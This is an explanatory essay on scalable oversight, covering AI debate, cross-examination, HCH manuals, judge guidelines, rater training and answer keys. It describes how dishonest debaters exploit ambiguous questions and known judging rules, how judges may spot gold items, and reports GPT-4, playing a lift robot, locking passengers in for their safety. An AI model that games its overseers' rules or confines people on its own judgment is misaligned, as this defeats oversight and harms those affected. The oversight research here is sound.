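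In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* listed cross-examination as a subject for future work. No published experiment appears to have tested it with human judges since then.

### Replacing copies with people

People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues designed two versions of cross-examination for human debaters. In one, Bob asks Alice what she meant in an earlier round. If her answer surprises him, they return to that round, Alice confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there. When they finish a debate without going back, each could predict the other's answers, which has the same effect as if both had committed to them from the start. This requires good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back so that it never ends.

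The other version uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners are out of the room, and both can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, he can challenge her answer. Alice's partner reads the debate and notes only up to the disputed claim, then answers the same question Alice did. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins. The idea is that an answer Alice has adapted to later events should look noticeably different from her partner's. The researchers had not tested this version and expected problems with it.

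Commenters soon found ways to misuse these challenges. Bob's partner has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even if the two answers are equally good. A team that expects to lose should therefore challenge an honest answer, even if a wrong guess means losing the debate. A challenge also shows the whole debate to the challenger's partner, so a team might make one just to share information.

One commenter suggested asking yes-or-no questions instead and having Bob win if Alice and her partner disagreed. The commenter noted that Bob could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well answer differently, such as a more elaborate version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Someone replied that a person comparing longer answers can recognise that "dog" and "canine" mean the same thing, so limiting answers to yes or no would make some tricks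 harder to catch. Dishonest partners could also agree to always say "yes", which would work unless one of them received the question in reversed form.

The proposal about yes-or-no questions would punish partners for any disagreement, even if both were honest and had read a question differently. It would be fair only if honest partners nearly always agreed. That depends on how clear the questions are, and an opponent who chooses them has an incentive to make them unclear.

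### What does the original question mean?

Cross-examination makes debaters explain their own claims, but the question itself can also be ambiguous. The OpenAI team found this in several physics questions that had seemed promising. While preparing arguments for the wrong answer, they noticed that the wording allowed a reasonable case for an answer other than the official one.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* analyses 24 debates in which the judge model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common falsehoods from language models. In six of those, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won with an interpretation that supported the wrong answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. Poor arguments from the honest debater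 caused two of the remaining errors, faulty logic by the judge caused one, and the last debate was impossible to settle without outside information.

The other 12 debates were about artificial logic puzzles. The judge's faulty reasoning caused 11 of those errors, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw. The sample is small and contains only errors, so it doesn't show how often a debater tries to exploit an ambiguous question and fails. It also provides little evidence about human judges.

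Cross-examining the dishonest debater would probably not have prevented those six errors, because a debater who picks a convenient interpretation of the question and keeps to it never contradicts herself. To settle the matter, the judge would have to know what the person who asked the question meant.

In the comments on the write-up, Barnes proposed defining a question's meaning as whatever a snapshot of its author, taken when the author wrote it, would say it meant in reply to further questions. If Ann could have asked a snapshot of Hugh whether he meant the cost for one traveller or two, it would have said two, and she would have told him that Alaska was cheaper.

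The proposal came up in a discussion about a question in which someone asks whether to have for dinner whatever the person answering thinks would be best. A commenter had suggested that such wording would let a yes-or-no debate produce any answer. Barnes noted that a snapshot of the author couldn't say whether this was equivalent to asking "should I eat potatoes tonight?", because the author doesn't know what the person answering thinks. The snapshot could say whether the two questions would be equivalent if that person favoured potatoes.

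Barnes was fairly comfortable with this definition for questions that debaters write during a debate. She was less sure about the top-level question. She thought it always amounted to "what should I do?" and would have to get its meaning from clarifications by the human who asked it, but she didn't know whether that meaning should include things the person hadn't known at the time. Hugh may never have considered whether "cheaper" should include the cost of boarding his dog. His snapshot would have to decide on the spot, and might decide differently if asked again.

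Some questions may have no definite meaning for a snapshot to reveal. Another commenter gave the example of whether viruses are alive, where people who understand the biology can stop asking for a yes or no. But the commenter pointed out that someone asking whether it is right to take action A or action B still has to choose one, however vague the word "right" may be.

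## What can written guidelines for judges settle?

If a written rule had required Ben and Carla to state how many travellers a price covers, Ann would have seen that their figures didn't match. Cross-examination deals with a double meaning after a debater has used it. If somebody foresees the problem, a project can instead write a guideline that sets one meaning for all its judges.

### The overseer's manual

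William Saunders, an alignment researcher, described three ways to picture the people in HCH. In the first, each person is a worker hired through Mechanical Turk who sees only the question, thinks about it briefly, and relies on common sense. One can argue that this is safe because the workers mean well, reason like humans, and exchange messages that others can read. Saunders found this argument incomplete. He worried that a large system of such workers might hand control to some unsafe process, on purpose or by accident, because nobody had designed the system to avoid that.

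In the second, a safety research team writes down 100 million questions that it believes cover all human reasoning. For each one, it lists the sub-questions to ask and writes simple code to combine the answers, so the "human" in HCH is a lookup in this table. In the third, the team writes a manual on splitting and answering questions, and hires someone to study and apply it under supervision. The team has run many experiments with similar people, so it knows roughly how such people will use the manual. Saunders compared this with translation. Nobody could write down the German for every ten-word English sentence, but a school can train people to translate any of them.

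A manual can make judges more consistent by settling which of two sensible readings to use. A commenter worried that errors would build up in HCH, as in Chinese whispers, because everyone understands words a little differently. Saunders replied that the manual could include definitions and examples of how to interpret questions. One entry might define "how long does it take to get X?" as the time until the person has X. The worker who received Hugh's passport question would then have included delivery without knowing anything about his trip. Common sense wouldn't have been enough, because processing time was also a sensible reading.

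Wei Dai objected that the table and the manual give up a reason people had been optimistic about HCH, the original hope that a system trained on human reasoning would cope with problems nobody had foreseen. If the worker only unpacks a table, the researchers again have to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system. Saunders partly agreed. He pointed out that a person can still notice a typo in a question and answer what the writer meant, which a literal table can't do. But he conceded that people notice and correct less when they see only small pieces of the work. Two workers can also differ more when the manual leaves more to their judgement.

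### Two instructions from the 2019 debate rules

The debate rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote in 2019 include a short manual for judges. Its first important instruction is to decide the debate based on the final round. Judges compare the last disputed claim with the same claim plus the objection to it, and say which is more accurate and helpful. They may read earlier rounds to find out what the claim means, but they shouldn't rule on the debate as a whole.

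Instructing judges to rule only on the final round makes them answer the same question. In the debate about prime numbers, the final round is about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one. Without that instruction, one judge might rule on that question while another rewarded Alice for arguing better overall. The judges can still differ in how much of the earlier debate they read, and so in what they take "between" to mean.

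A smaller instruction covers debates that end early because the debaters have conceded every objection. Judges should assume that they themselves would probably have accepted those objections, and that there are no other obvious objections. Otherwise each judge would have to guess what the lack of further argument meant.

The second important instruction is to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater caught in a lie therefore loses, and any claim that both sides accept counts as true. Barnes and colleagues thought judges would find it much easier to look for evidence of a lie than to weigh the overall strength of two cases. The instruction also gives judges the same level of trust. Without it, some judges might be suspicious enough to doubt a figure that both debaters had accepted, and others might not.

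The assumption can be false, since both debaters may lie. Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't change how the best debaters would play, as long as judges who follow the instruction prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. Suppose an honest debater beats a dishonest one in 70% of debates. If both lie, they can't both win more than half, so at least one would do better by switching to honesty and winning 70%. If both are honest and evenly matched, each wins half, and one who started lying would fall to 30%. Mutual honesty is therefore the only stable outcome, however badly judges behave when both sides lie.

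That argument applies to debaters who already play well, which AI systems don't do at the start of training. Barnes and colleagues wrote that they hadn't fully worked out how the assumption might affect training. One possible problem is that two copies of the same model could share a mistaken belief. If both debaters accepted the same false figure, a judge following the instruction would have to accept it too, and the winner would be rewarded for an answer that relied on it.

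The wording isn't consistent either. The judge reads in the rules that "exactly one" debater is trying to be helpful and truthful, but in the explanation further down that "at least one" is. If two honest debaters have read a question differently, as Ben and Carla did, a judge following "exactly one" has to treat one of them as a liar, while a judge following "at least one" can conclude that both are honest and look for the misunderstanding. Barnes and colleagues don't report measuring whether either wording made judges agree more.

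### Drafting and revising a rule

Guidelines usually need several rounds of testing. A project team writes a draft, has a few judges apply it separately to the same items, and examines each disagreement in their verdicts. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, attribute these disagreements either to a judge misapplying the guideline or to the guideline being unclear or incomplete.

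When judges disagree, their verdicts alone often don't show whether a rule is unclear or two rules conflict. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they based each label on, and proposes that they do so for every item. If two judges cite the same rule for opposite verdicts, its wording is probably the problem. If they cite different rules, the rules may conflict.

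Someone has to decide the disputed cases and revise the guidelines. The judges then rejudge the earlier items under the new wording, because a change that fixes one case can cause a problem in another. When the results are good enough, the project team stops revising the guidelines, gives them a version number, and records that number with each verdict. Without the version number, a change in the guidelines could be mistaken for a change in the AI system or the judge.

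Suppose a project drafts the rule "Accept a claim if the evidence supports it" and tests it on two claims from the holiday debate. In one, Bob claims that Hugh's passport will arrive within three weeks and quotes the passport office saying that the expedited service takes two weeks. In the other, he claims that Bali is warmer than Alaska and quotes average temperatures for one city in each place.

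| Wording of the rule | Passport claim | Temperature claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a claim if the evidence supports it. | Judges split | All accept |
| Accept a claim only if it follows from the quoted evidence, with no further assumptions. | All reject | Judges split |
| Accept a claim only if it follows from the quoted evidence and facts that any adult would know. | All reject | All accept |

Under the draft, some judges accept the passport claim because two weeks is less than three, and others reject it because the quotation doesn't mention delivery. The project decides that the second group is right and forbids further assumptions. Judges now agree on the passport claim but disagree on the Alaska claim, because some object that one city isn't the whole state. They had agreed on the Alaska claim before, and the project would not have noticed the change without rechecking it.

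The second revision lets judges use common knowledge. Any adult knows that Alaska is cold, but few know how long the passport office takes to deliver, so both claims now get the intended verdict. Judges might still disagree about whether any adult would know a third claim, that flights to Bali cost more during school holidays. The project could keep revising the guidelines, or it could decide that such claims are rare enough to leave unresolved.

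### Detailed instructions and short ones

A project first has to decide whether it wants judges to agree. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask people for their own view, from prescriptive ones, which ask them to apply a view someone else has written down. Descriptive instructions suit a survey of what people believe, while prescriptive ones suit a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy. They consider neither better in general, but argue that a project that doesn't choose between them gets data unsuited to either purpose.

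Guidelines that prescribe an answer and guidelines that invite judges' own opinions both have a place in oversight. Whether melting ice makes a tub overflow has a right answer, so a judge's personal view of physics is irrelevant. But when people weigh cost against convenience to compare two transit designs, the spread of their opinions may be the information the project needs, and a prescriptive rule would hide it.

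To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment in 2021 in which 60 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three sets of instructions, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
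| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Two annotators in the same group disagreed on about one post in four without the detailed guidelines, and on about one in sixteen with them. The short definition didn't help. People who received it disagreed on much the same posts as people giving their personal opinion, which suggests that they relied on their own views. A one-line instruction to debate judges to pick "the most accurate and helpful" answer might have as little effect.

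The experiment covered one topic and one set of guidelines. It didn't test whether the labels were correct, and for hate speech it is hard to define a correct label except as one that follows the guidelines.

### Six groups, six guidelines

People who separately write guidelines for the same task can end up with different but reasonable-looking standards. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had six pairs of researchers write guidelines for rating chatbot replies. Every pair started from the same one-line definitions of three qualities, which they rated from 1 to 5: how appropriate a reply was, how much information it conveyed, and how much it resembled what a human would say.

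Two of the pairs followed a strict procedure. They rated 50 replies independently and then discussed their differences for up to 30 minutes. If their average kappa was below 0.7, they rated the same 50 again in a new order. Once it reached 0.7, they moved on to 50 new replies. At the end they rated 400 more, wrote their guidelines separately, and merged them.

Both pairs' agreement dropped when they moved to the second set, because the new replies raised cases they hadn't discussed. They reached 0.7 on that set at their second attempt. Reaching 0.7 on familiar replies therefore didn't show that their rules would work on others. The other four pairs worked on new replies every time, and none reached 0.7.

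The pairs settled on different rules. To score information, Group 1 looked at how specific a reply was to the conversation, while Group 2 looked at its length and whether it was factually correct. Group 6 more or less counted facts. The reply "Park street is great" scores 4 out of 5 under Group 1's guidelines, because it mentions something specific in a vague way. It would probably score 2 under Group 6's, because it contains only one piece of information.

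These choices could reverse the results. Lee and colleagues compared replies from nine chatbot versions and the original human speakers. GPT-3 had the highest average information score of the ten (4.31) under the guidelines written by Group 4, but came second from last (2.56) under Group 6's.

Lee and colleagues then gave the guidelines to crowd workers who had first shown they could match the researchers. For the four groups without repeated items, workers' average kappa for information was 0.31 when they used the same guidelines and 0.22 when they used different ones. For appropriateness, the figures were 0.42 and 0.38. The pairs had understood appropriateness in similar ways from the start, so it mattered less whose guidelines a worker had. The workers' low agreement also shows how much is lost when people only read the rules. The researchers had argued the rules out, so they knew the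 reason for each one and had seen the cases behind it.

### The same rules in the hands of AI judges

Researchers have recently tested written rules on AI models acting as judges. The results may not carry over to people, but using models allows tests on a scale that would be expensive with human judges. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge whether chatbot responses complied with each of 56 rules, which were adapted from principles that Anthropic had published for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the responses. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened on more than 85% of responses.

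They also tried to rewrite rules so that different readers would agree. A single model played twelve readers, each told to interpret the rule in a different way, such as narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. He and colleagues measured disagreement about a response with Shannon entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of readers who gave verdict y. D is 0 if all twelve readers give the same verdict, about 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split six to six on a yes-or-no verdict. Another model proposed new wordings after seeing responses on which the readers had disagreed strongly. In one version of the method, it proposed ten wordings per round, and the one with the least disagreement went through to the next round.

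On 5,000 new responses, the best revisions lowered average disagreement for all five rules tested. Disagreement over the rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" started at 0.413, about the level that one dissenter on every response would produce. It fell to 0.033 after He et al. changed the rule to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

Low disagreement doesn't show that a revised rule is good, because a rule that every response satisfies would bring disagreement down to 0 and be useless. He and colleagues guarded against this in part by penalising large edits in one version of their method, and by keeping revisions that a majority of seven people thought had not substantially changed the rule's meaning. Even so, one rule went from requiring responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery to requiring that they not "promote or condone" them. A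 soup recipe clearly satisfies the new version, but judges could disagree about whether it satisfies the old one. He and colleagues state that more consistent judgements don't guarantee that a rule does what its author intended.

Giving judges the same written guidelines doesn't guarantee that they will apply the same standard. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether AI solutions to hard science problems derived their answers or used invalid shortcuts, such as guessing. The rules couldn't forbid trying out candidate answers, because this is a valid method for some problems if the solver covers every possibility. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions under written guidelines, and three AI models judged the same solutions under similar rules and voted.

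Ren and colleagues revised the models' rules to handle borderline cases better. GPT-5.2 flagged too many solutions under the final, strictest version, so the researchers gave it the previous version and used the final one for the other two models. The models came closest to the experts' standard when they did not all use the same version. Strict and lenient human judges might also need different wording, though nobody has shown that here.

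The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions. This is only modestly better than the roughly 65% that a judge who never flagged anything would have achieved, because the experts flagged about 35% of solutions. The reported counts give a kappa of about 0.45. Only one expert labelled each solution, so it is unclear how much more closely two experts would have agreed with each other.

### Where written rules run out

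A study by He and colleagues gives an example of rules that settle less than they seem to. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to play a robot that operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. After news that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple got into the lift and asked for the lobby. The model locked them in to keep them safe. Later it let them out, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good. The same law could support both decisions because it doesn't rank the harm of infection against the harm of confinement.

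When two rules conflict, a further rule could rank them, but every new rule can also conflict with the existing ones. Ten rules make 45 pairs and 56 rules make 1,540. Most pairs never conflict, but somebody has to find the ones that do. A rule to be as helpful as possible to the user often conflicts with rules about safety, as He and colleagues note. Legal systems handle some conflicts by ranking their sources, as when federal law in the United States overrides state law. A project could rank its rules in the same way, but a judge would still have to notice that two of them applied.

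Long manuals also take time to read. Röttger and colleagues mention a 300-page set of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021. Barnes and colleagues allowed ten minutes for judging a debate, which leaves little time to look anything up. Judges who rely on memory may remember different parts of the manual. Projects can train judges with practice items and feedback, but a longer manual needs more training.

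A shared rule can also lead a whole panel to the same wrong answer, even when every judge follows it. Under the last version of the evidence rule, all the judges reject the claim that Hugh's passport will arrive in time. They are right, because delivery took eight days. Had it taken four, the passport would have arrived with three days to spare, and they would all have rejected a true claim. The rule treats what the quotations support as a proxy for what is true, and a dishonest debater who knows the manual can look for cases where the two differ. Group 6's rule for information has a similar weakness, since a system trained on it could score well by padding its replies with facts nobody wanted.

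Lee and colleagues cite an earlier project in which crowd workers and experts judged summaries. The crowd workers agreed with each other reasonably well and the experts agreed with each other strongly, but the two groups' ratings were unrelated.

Defenders of written rules can reply that courts face the same difficulties and are still fairly predictable. Judges follow precedent, deciding a new case the same way as similar earlier ones unless there is a relevant difference. Higher courts hear appeals and correct lower courts that have misread a law. An oversight project could keep a searchable record of disputed items with the reasons for each decision, and let judges refer hard cases to a senior panel whose rulings would bind everyone. A judge could then look up one similar case instead of reading the whole manual, and the project wouldn't need to foresee every problem, which partly answers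 Wei Dai.

He and colleagues recommend learning from these institutions, but they tested rewritten rules and instructions on how to read them, not precedent or appeals. Precedent can also cause problems, because judges can disagree about whether two cases are alike, and a bad early ruling spreads to every later case until somebody overturns it. Lee and colleagues chose their title because their six groups had behaved like countries with separate common law, each building on its own past decisions and moving away from the others. One shared record would prevent that within a project, but two companies with separate records could still train their systems to different standards.

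Appeals only help when somebody suspects a mistake. Ann had two plausible prices from two careful people, and no reason to refer either price to anyone else.

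## Do worked examples and calibration exercises make judges agree?

The last version of the evidence rule let judges disagree about whether "any adult" knows that flights to Bali cost more during school holidays. A longer definition of "any adult" would probably create new borderline cases. It is quicker to show every judge the Bali claim marked "accept".

### What an example settles

Examples help most when they lie close to the line between two verdicts. Suppose a project trains its judges to accept the claim that Alaska is colder than Bali, which nearly every adult knows, and to reject the claim that the passport office sends documents by second-class post, which hardly anyone knows. Most judges would have decided both of these typical cases correctly without help, and they can still draw the line anywhere between them.

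A pair of borderline examples, one accepted and one rejected, shows judges more precisely where the line is. The project might accept the claim that flights to Bali cost more during school holidays and reject the claim that they cost more on Fridays than on Tuesdays. The claims have the same subject and form, so a judge can see that the difference is how many people would know them.

Exam boards have compared typical examples with borderline ones. *Tools for the trade* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) describes an experiment with examiners marking English papers for the GCSE, a qualification that pupils in England take at sixteen. The mark scheme divided the marks into bands and described the work that belonged in each. One group of examiners received sample scripts from the middle of a band, another received scripts with the lowest marks in a band, and a third received none. All three groups'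 marks were about equally far from those of the Principal Examiner, who sets the standard for the paper, but the group with mid-band scripts marked more severely than the others. Perhaps they took a typical script as the minimum for its band and put slightly weaker scripts in the band below. Debate judges who see only typical examples of acceptable claims might become too strict in the same way.

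Judges can also learn the wrong lesson from a few examples. A judge who has seen only the two claims about flight prices might conclude that claims about holidays are acceptable and claims about days of the week aren't. He would then accept a claim that hotels in Bali require a three-night stay at Easter. It helps to write down the reason for each verdict and to add examples that break the false pattern, such as an accepted claim that most post offices close on Sundays.

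A growing file of decided cases supplies more examples, but disputed cases are unusual, and a new judge who learned only from them might look for a difficulty in every claim. The file also soon becomes too long to study, since three disputes a week would add about 150 cases in a year. A project could teach new judges a small selection, mixed with typical cases, and keep the rest for them to search. If two entries conflict, somebody has to withdraw one, or judges will be able to cite a precedent for either verdict.

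### A calibration session

Organisational psychologists call the usual format frame-of-reference training, because it gives all raters the same standard to compare performances with. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 45-minute version for groups of three to ten people learning to rate managers. The trainer read out definitions of five qualities, such as decisiveness, and described strong and weak behaviour for each. The group then rated the manager in a practice video, wrote their ratings on a whiteboard and discussed them, and the trainer explained what the right ratings were and why.

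A session for debate judges could follow the same pattern. Four judges read the same 20 claims and write down their verdicts and reasons without conferring. They should do this before they see any official verdict. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) report in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* that medical examiners engaged less with an example if they already knew the expert panel's score. Next, the judges compare verdicts and explain their reasons, starting with the claims that divided them most. Someone with authority then decides each disputed claim and records the verdict with a reason. The reason has to be convincing, because some of the medical examiners dismissed the panel's score when its justification did not convince them.

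The judges then need a new set of claims, since high agreement on the old ones may only show that they remember the decisions. The scores below are invented. The project randomly divided 40 claims with known answers into two sets of 20, and the judges discussed only one set.

| Invented scores for four judges | All agree | Three to one | Two to two | Average agreement between two judges | Correct verdicts |
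|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed claims, before | 8 | 8 | 4 | 67% | 65% |
| Discussed claims, after | 17 | 2 | 1 | 92% | 68% |
| New claims, after | 11 | 6 | 3 | 75% | 65% |

Agreement rose by 25 percentage points on the claims the judges had discussed, but was only 8 points higher on the new ones. Even that difference could be luck, because three easier claims in the new set would produce it. Accuracy hardly changed. In this example, the judges were unanimous on nine more claims after the discussion, but they were wrong about three of them.

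Later checks test for drift, a gradual change in the standard a judge applies. Comparing judges with each other won't reveal drift if they all drift in the same direction, so the project has to occasionally give judges old claims again and compare the new verdicts with the recorded ones.

### Evidence from workplaces

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed four ways of training people to rate staff. These were teaching raters a common standard (frame-of-reference training), warning them about common errors, explaining the qualities they had to rate, and teaching them to observe and record behaviour. According to Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, the review covered 29 comparative studies and found moderate benefits from all four methods, with frame-of-reference training improving accuracy the most. *Rater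 training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy.

"Accuracy" in this research means closeness to experts' ratings. Roch and colleagues found that it improved most on two measures. Behavioural accuracy is how correctly raters report what they observed. Borman's differential accuracy is the correlation, calculated separately for each quality, between a rater's scores for different people and the experts' scores for the same people. A rater who gives everyone a point too many can still do well on this second measure, so debate judges could do well on it and still disagree about which claims to accept. If two judges rank 20 claims in the same order, but one accepts the top twelve and the other accepts the top eight, they will disagree about four claims.

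Gorman and colleagues add that experts sometimes disagree, and that researchers define the "true" score in different ways. For their own data, three graduate students with experience of such ratings rated each video separately, then met to agree on its "true" score.

McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately, with a stricter control group than earlier studies had used. Practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the gain. The explanatory part made raters agree with each other more but didn't make them more accurate than the control group, so anyone who measured only agreement would have thought the explanations were working.

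Warnings about bias may not help much either. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to accuracy training, training about rating errors, both, or neither. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate. Training about errors reduced the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences every score, but did not change accuracy. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training. Simply telling debate judges to beware of belief bias might also have little effect on how often they are right.

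Training may still help more than adding raters. In a simulated hiring exercise, Wirz, Melchers and colleagues found that training affected accuracy more than the number of assessors did, although larger teams were also more accurate in most conditions.

### Evidence from examiners

The results for examiners are weaker. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies of rater training for doctors who assess trainees, and 10 showed no effect. Many of the studies were small enough to miss a real effect.

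*Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools. Each examiner scored two videos of students discussing asthma treatment with a patient. A randomly chosen half first had a 35-minute session in which they scored two other students on the same task, read an expert panel's scores and reasons, and discussed them with colleagues. The other half, the control group, had the session afterwards.

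| | Session before scoring | Session after scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from the average score (maximum score 27) | 3.02 | 2.51 |
| Examiners who failed the borderline student, as the panel had | 37% | 21% |
| Examiners who passed the good student, as the panel had | 89% | 94% |

The session didn't bring examiners' scores closer together. The difference in the first row is small enough to be chance, as is the one in the last row. The session did make examiners more likely to fail the borderline student, which Yeates and colleagues count as an improvement because the panel had failed that student. But the panel members' scores for the student ranged from 10 to 21, and most examiners in both groups disagreed with the verdict. The panel may have been right or just stricter than most examiners.

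Among 60 examiners whose first score was far from the average, those who had the session beforehand were closer together on the borderline student. The median distance was 3.02 points for them and 4.70 for the control group. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers picked the outliers. Control examiners scored one of the two test videos first, so their group would include people selected for an unusual score on a video that then counted in the comparison. The other group scored a practice video first.

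Longer training may work better. Yeates and colleagues cite a programme of six hours over three months that moderately reduced differences between assessors. Reviewers disagree about what some trials showed. Vergis and colleagues credit a four-day workshop with making raters more consistent for at least eight months, whereas Yeates and colleagues say the same workshop made assessors stricter but had little effect on the range of their scores.

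How quickly any benefit fades is also unclear. In a 1980 experiment that Thampy and colleagues review, examiners who had two and a half hours of training were no more consistent two months later. Nobody tested them sooner, so the effect may have worn off or the training may never have worked. By contrast, in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues, 2023), physical therapists who had two 90-minute online sessions were still more accurate than a control group a month later. According to Thampy and colleagues, the therapists who were already accurate gained nothing.

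Discussion may add little to the benefit of worked examples. Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2010), in *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking*, had 24 psychology examiners mark practice answers, then open a sealed envelope containing a team leader's marks and explanations. Half also attended a meeting. On nearly all questions, the examiners' marks moved closer to the team leader's, and the improvement carried over to very similar questions they hadn't practised. The meeting added little, and on some essay questions the examiners who hadn't attended improved more. On one question worth four marks, everyone got worse. Every examiner received some training, so part of the general improvement may have come from marking more answers.

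Greatorex and colleagues report a similar result for history examiners. The examiners marked about as consistently whether the Principal Examiner imposed an interpretation at a meeting, the examiners agreed on one at a meeting, or there was no meeting. Yet 35 of them rated such meetings in a questionnaire, giving an average of 6.25 out of 7 for usefulness in standardising marking. Judges' opinions of a session are therefore a poor guide to whether it helped.

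### How sure should a judge be?

In the trial by Yeates and colleagues, examiners who had the session first were slightly more confident that their scores would match other examiners' scores, but their scores matched no better. Improving confidence calibration takes a different exercise, in which judges give a probability for each answer, find out which answers were right, and after many items compare their confidence with how often they were right.

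A scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The Brier score has the useful property that judges do best by being honest. If a judge believes an answer is right with probability p but reports q, his expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what he reports, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so he should report what he believes.

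A seemingly simpler rule would score judges by the distance between the report and the outcome. The expected score would then be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. A judge who is 70% sure would expect a score of 0.42 if he reported 70%, but 0.30 if he claimed to be certain. Because lower scores are better, paying judges by this rule would encourage them to exaggerate their confidence.

Even with a good scoring rule, feedback is slow to reveal overconfidence when a judge is nearly certain. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out needed the most precision in this range. Suppose a judge always claims 99% confidence but is right 96% of the time. Claiming 99% instead of 96% worsens his expected Brier score by only 0.0009. He also has a 13% chance of judging 50 debates without a mistake, which would seem to justify his confidence.

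The best-known evidence that training improves probability estimates comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast political events in tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) used four years of these tournaments to test a short course on reasoning about probabilities. The course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. Forecasters can improve their Brier scores by becoming less overconfident or by getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so the gain doesn't show how much the course reduced overconfidence.

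Michael and colleagues suggested giving future debate judges calibration training and continuous feedback. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned debate judges, or people in recursive question-answering, to receive training or not. In the human experiment for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each participant judged only one debate. This kept one debate from influencing the verdict on another, but it means the experiment can't show whether judges improve with practice and feedback.

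### When the answer key is the problem

Feedback and drift checks both need gold items, which are items with an agreed answer. Exam boards routinely insert answers that a senior examiner or panel has already marked into an examiner's on-screen work at regular intervals, with the official marks hidden (Curcin, 2010, *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement*). For many exams, according to *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*, an examiner is acceptable only if their marks stay within a set range around those of the Principal Examiner or team leader.

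Marking judges against an answer key rewards agreement with whoever wrote it. Suppose a gold item asks what a week in Alaska costs, and its author, assuming one traveller, sets the answer at $1,800. Carla assumes two people and answers $2,300, which the project marks as wrong. After a few such corrections she assumes one traveller, as Ben does. They now agree, but both their answers are wrong for Hugh's trip with his daughter. A project can catch some of these mistakes by letting judges challenge the answer key and by reviewing any gold item where many careful judges disagree with it.

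Judges may also start to recognise gold items. If one debate in 20 is a gold item and a judge reads 100 debates a week, he sees five gold items a week and gets through a stock of 50 in ten weeks. Even new items can stand out if they are older, shorter or clearer than the real work. A judge who spots them may take more care over them, and his record on them will then overstate the quality of his ordinary judgements.

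The hardest oversight questions have no agreed answer for an answer key. A project can partly work around this by choosing a question that someone can settle by reading a long document, keeping the document from the judge, and seeing whether a debate leads him to the right answer. It can also wait for events to settle a question, as forecasters do, or plant a known error in an argument and see whether judges notice. These methods test judges on questions that somebody can already answer. The examiners who worked with Raikes and colleagues carried their improvement over to very similar questions, but practice at finding out how long it takes to get a passport may not help a judge choose between two transit plans for a city, because the two tasks are not very similar.

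## How consistent were the human judges in debate experiments?

In the main debate experiments with human judges, only one judge decided each debate. Measuring agreement between judges requires at least two verdicts on the same debate, so neither kappa nor percentage agreement can be calculated for these experiments.

The experiments compare each judge's verdicts with known right answers, so they show how much judges differed in accuracy. But equally accurate judges may not agree. Two judges who each get 80 of 100 debates right agree on all 100 if they make the same 20 mistakes, but on only 60 if they have no mistakes in common.

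### Students judging students

In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested short debates in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. Neither kind made judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues offer some possible reasons. Judges could look at the text for 90 seconds, so they may have learned enough by skimming it to pay little attention to the arguments. Debaters also answered each other at most once, so they had less reason to avoid claims that an opponent could refute.

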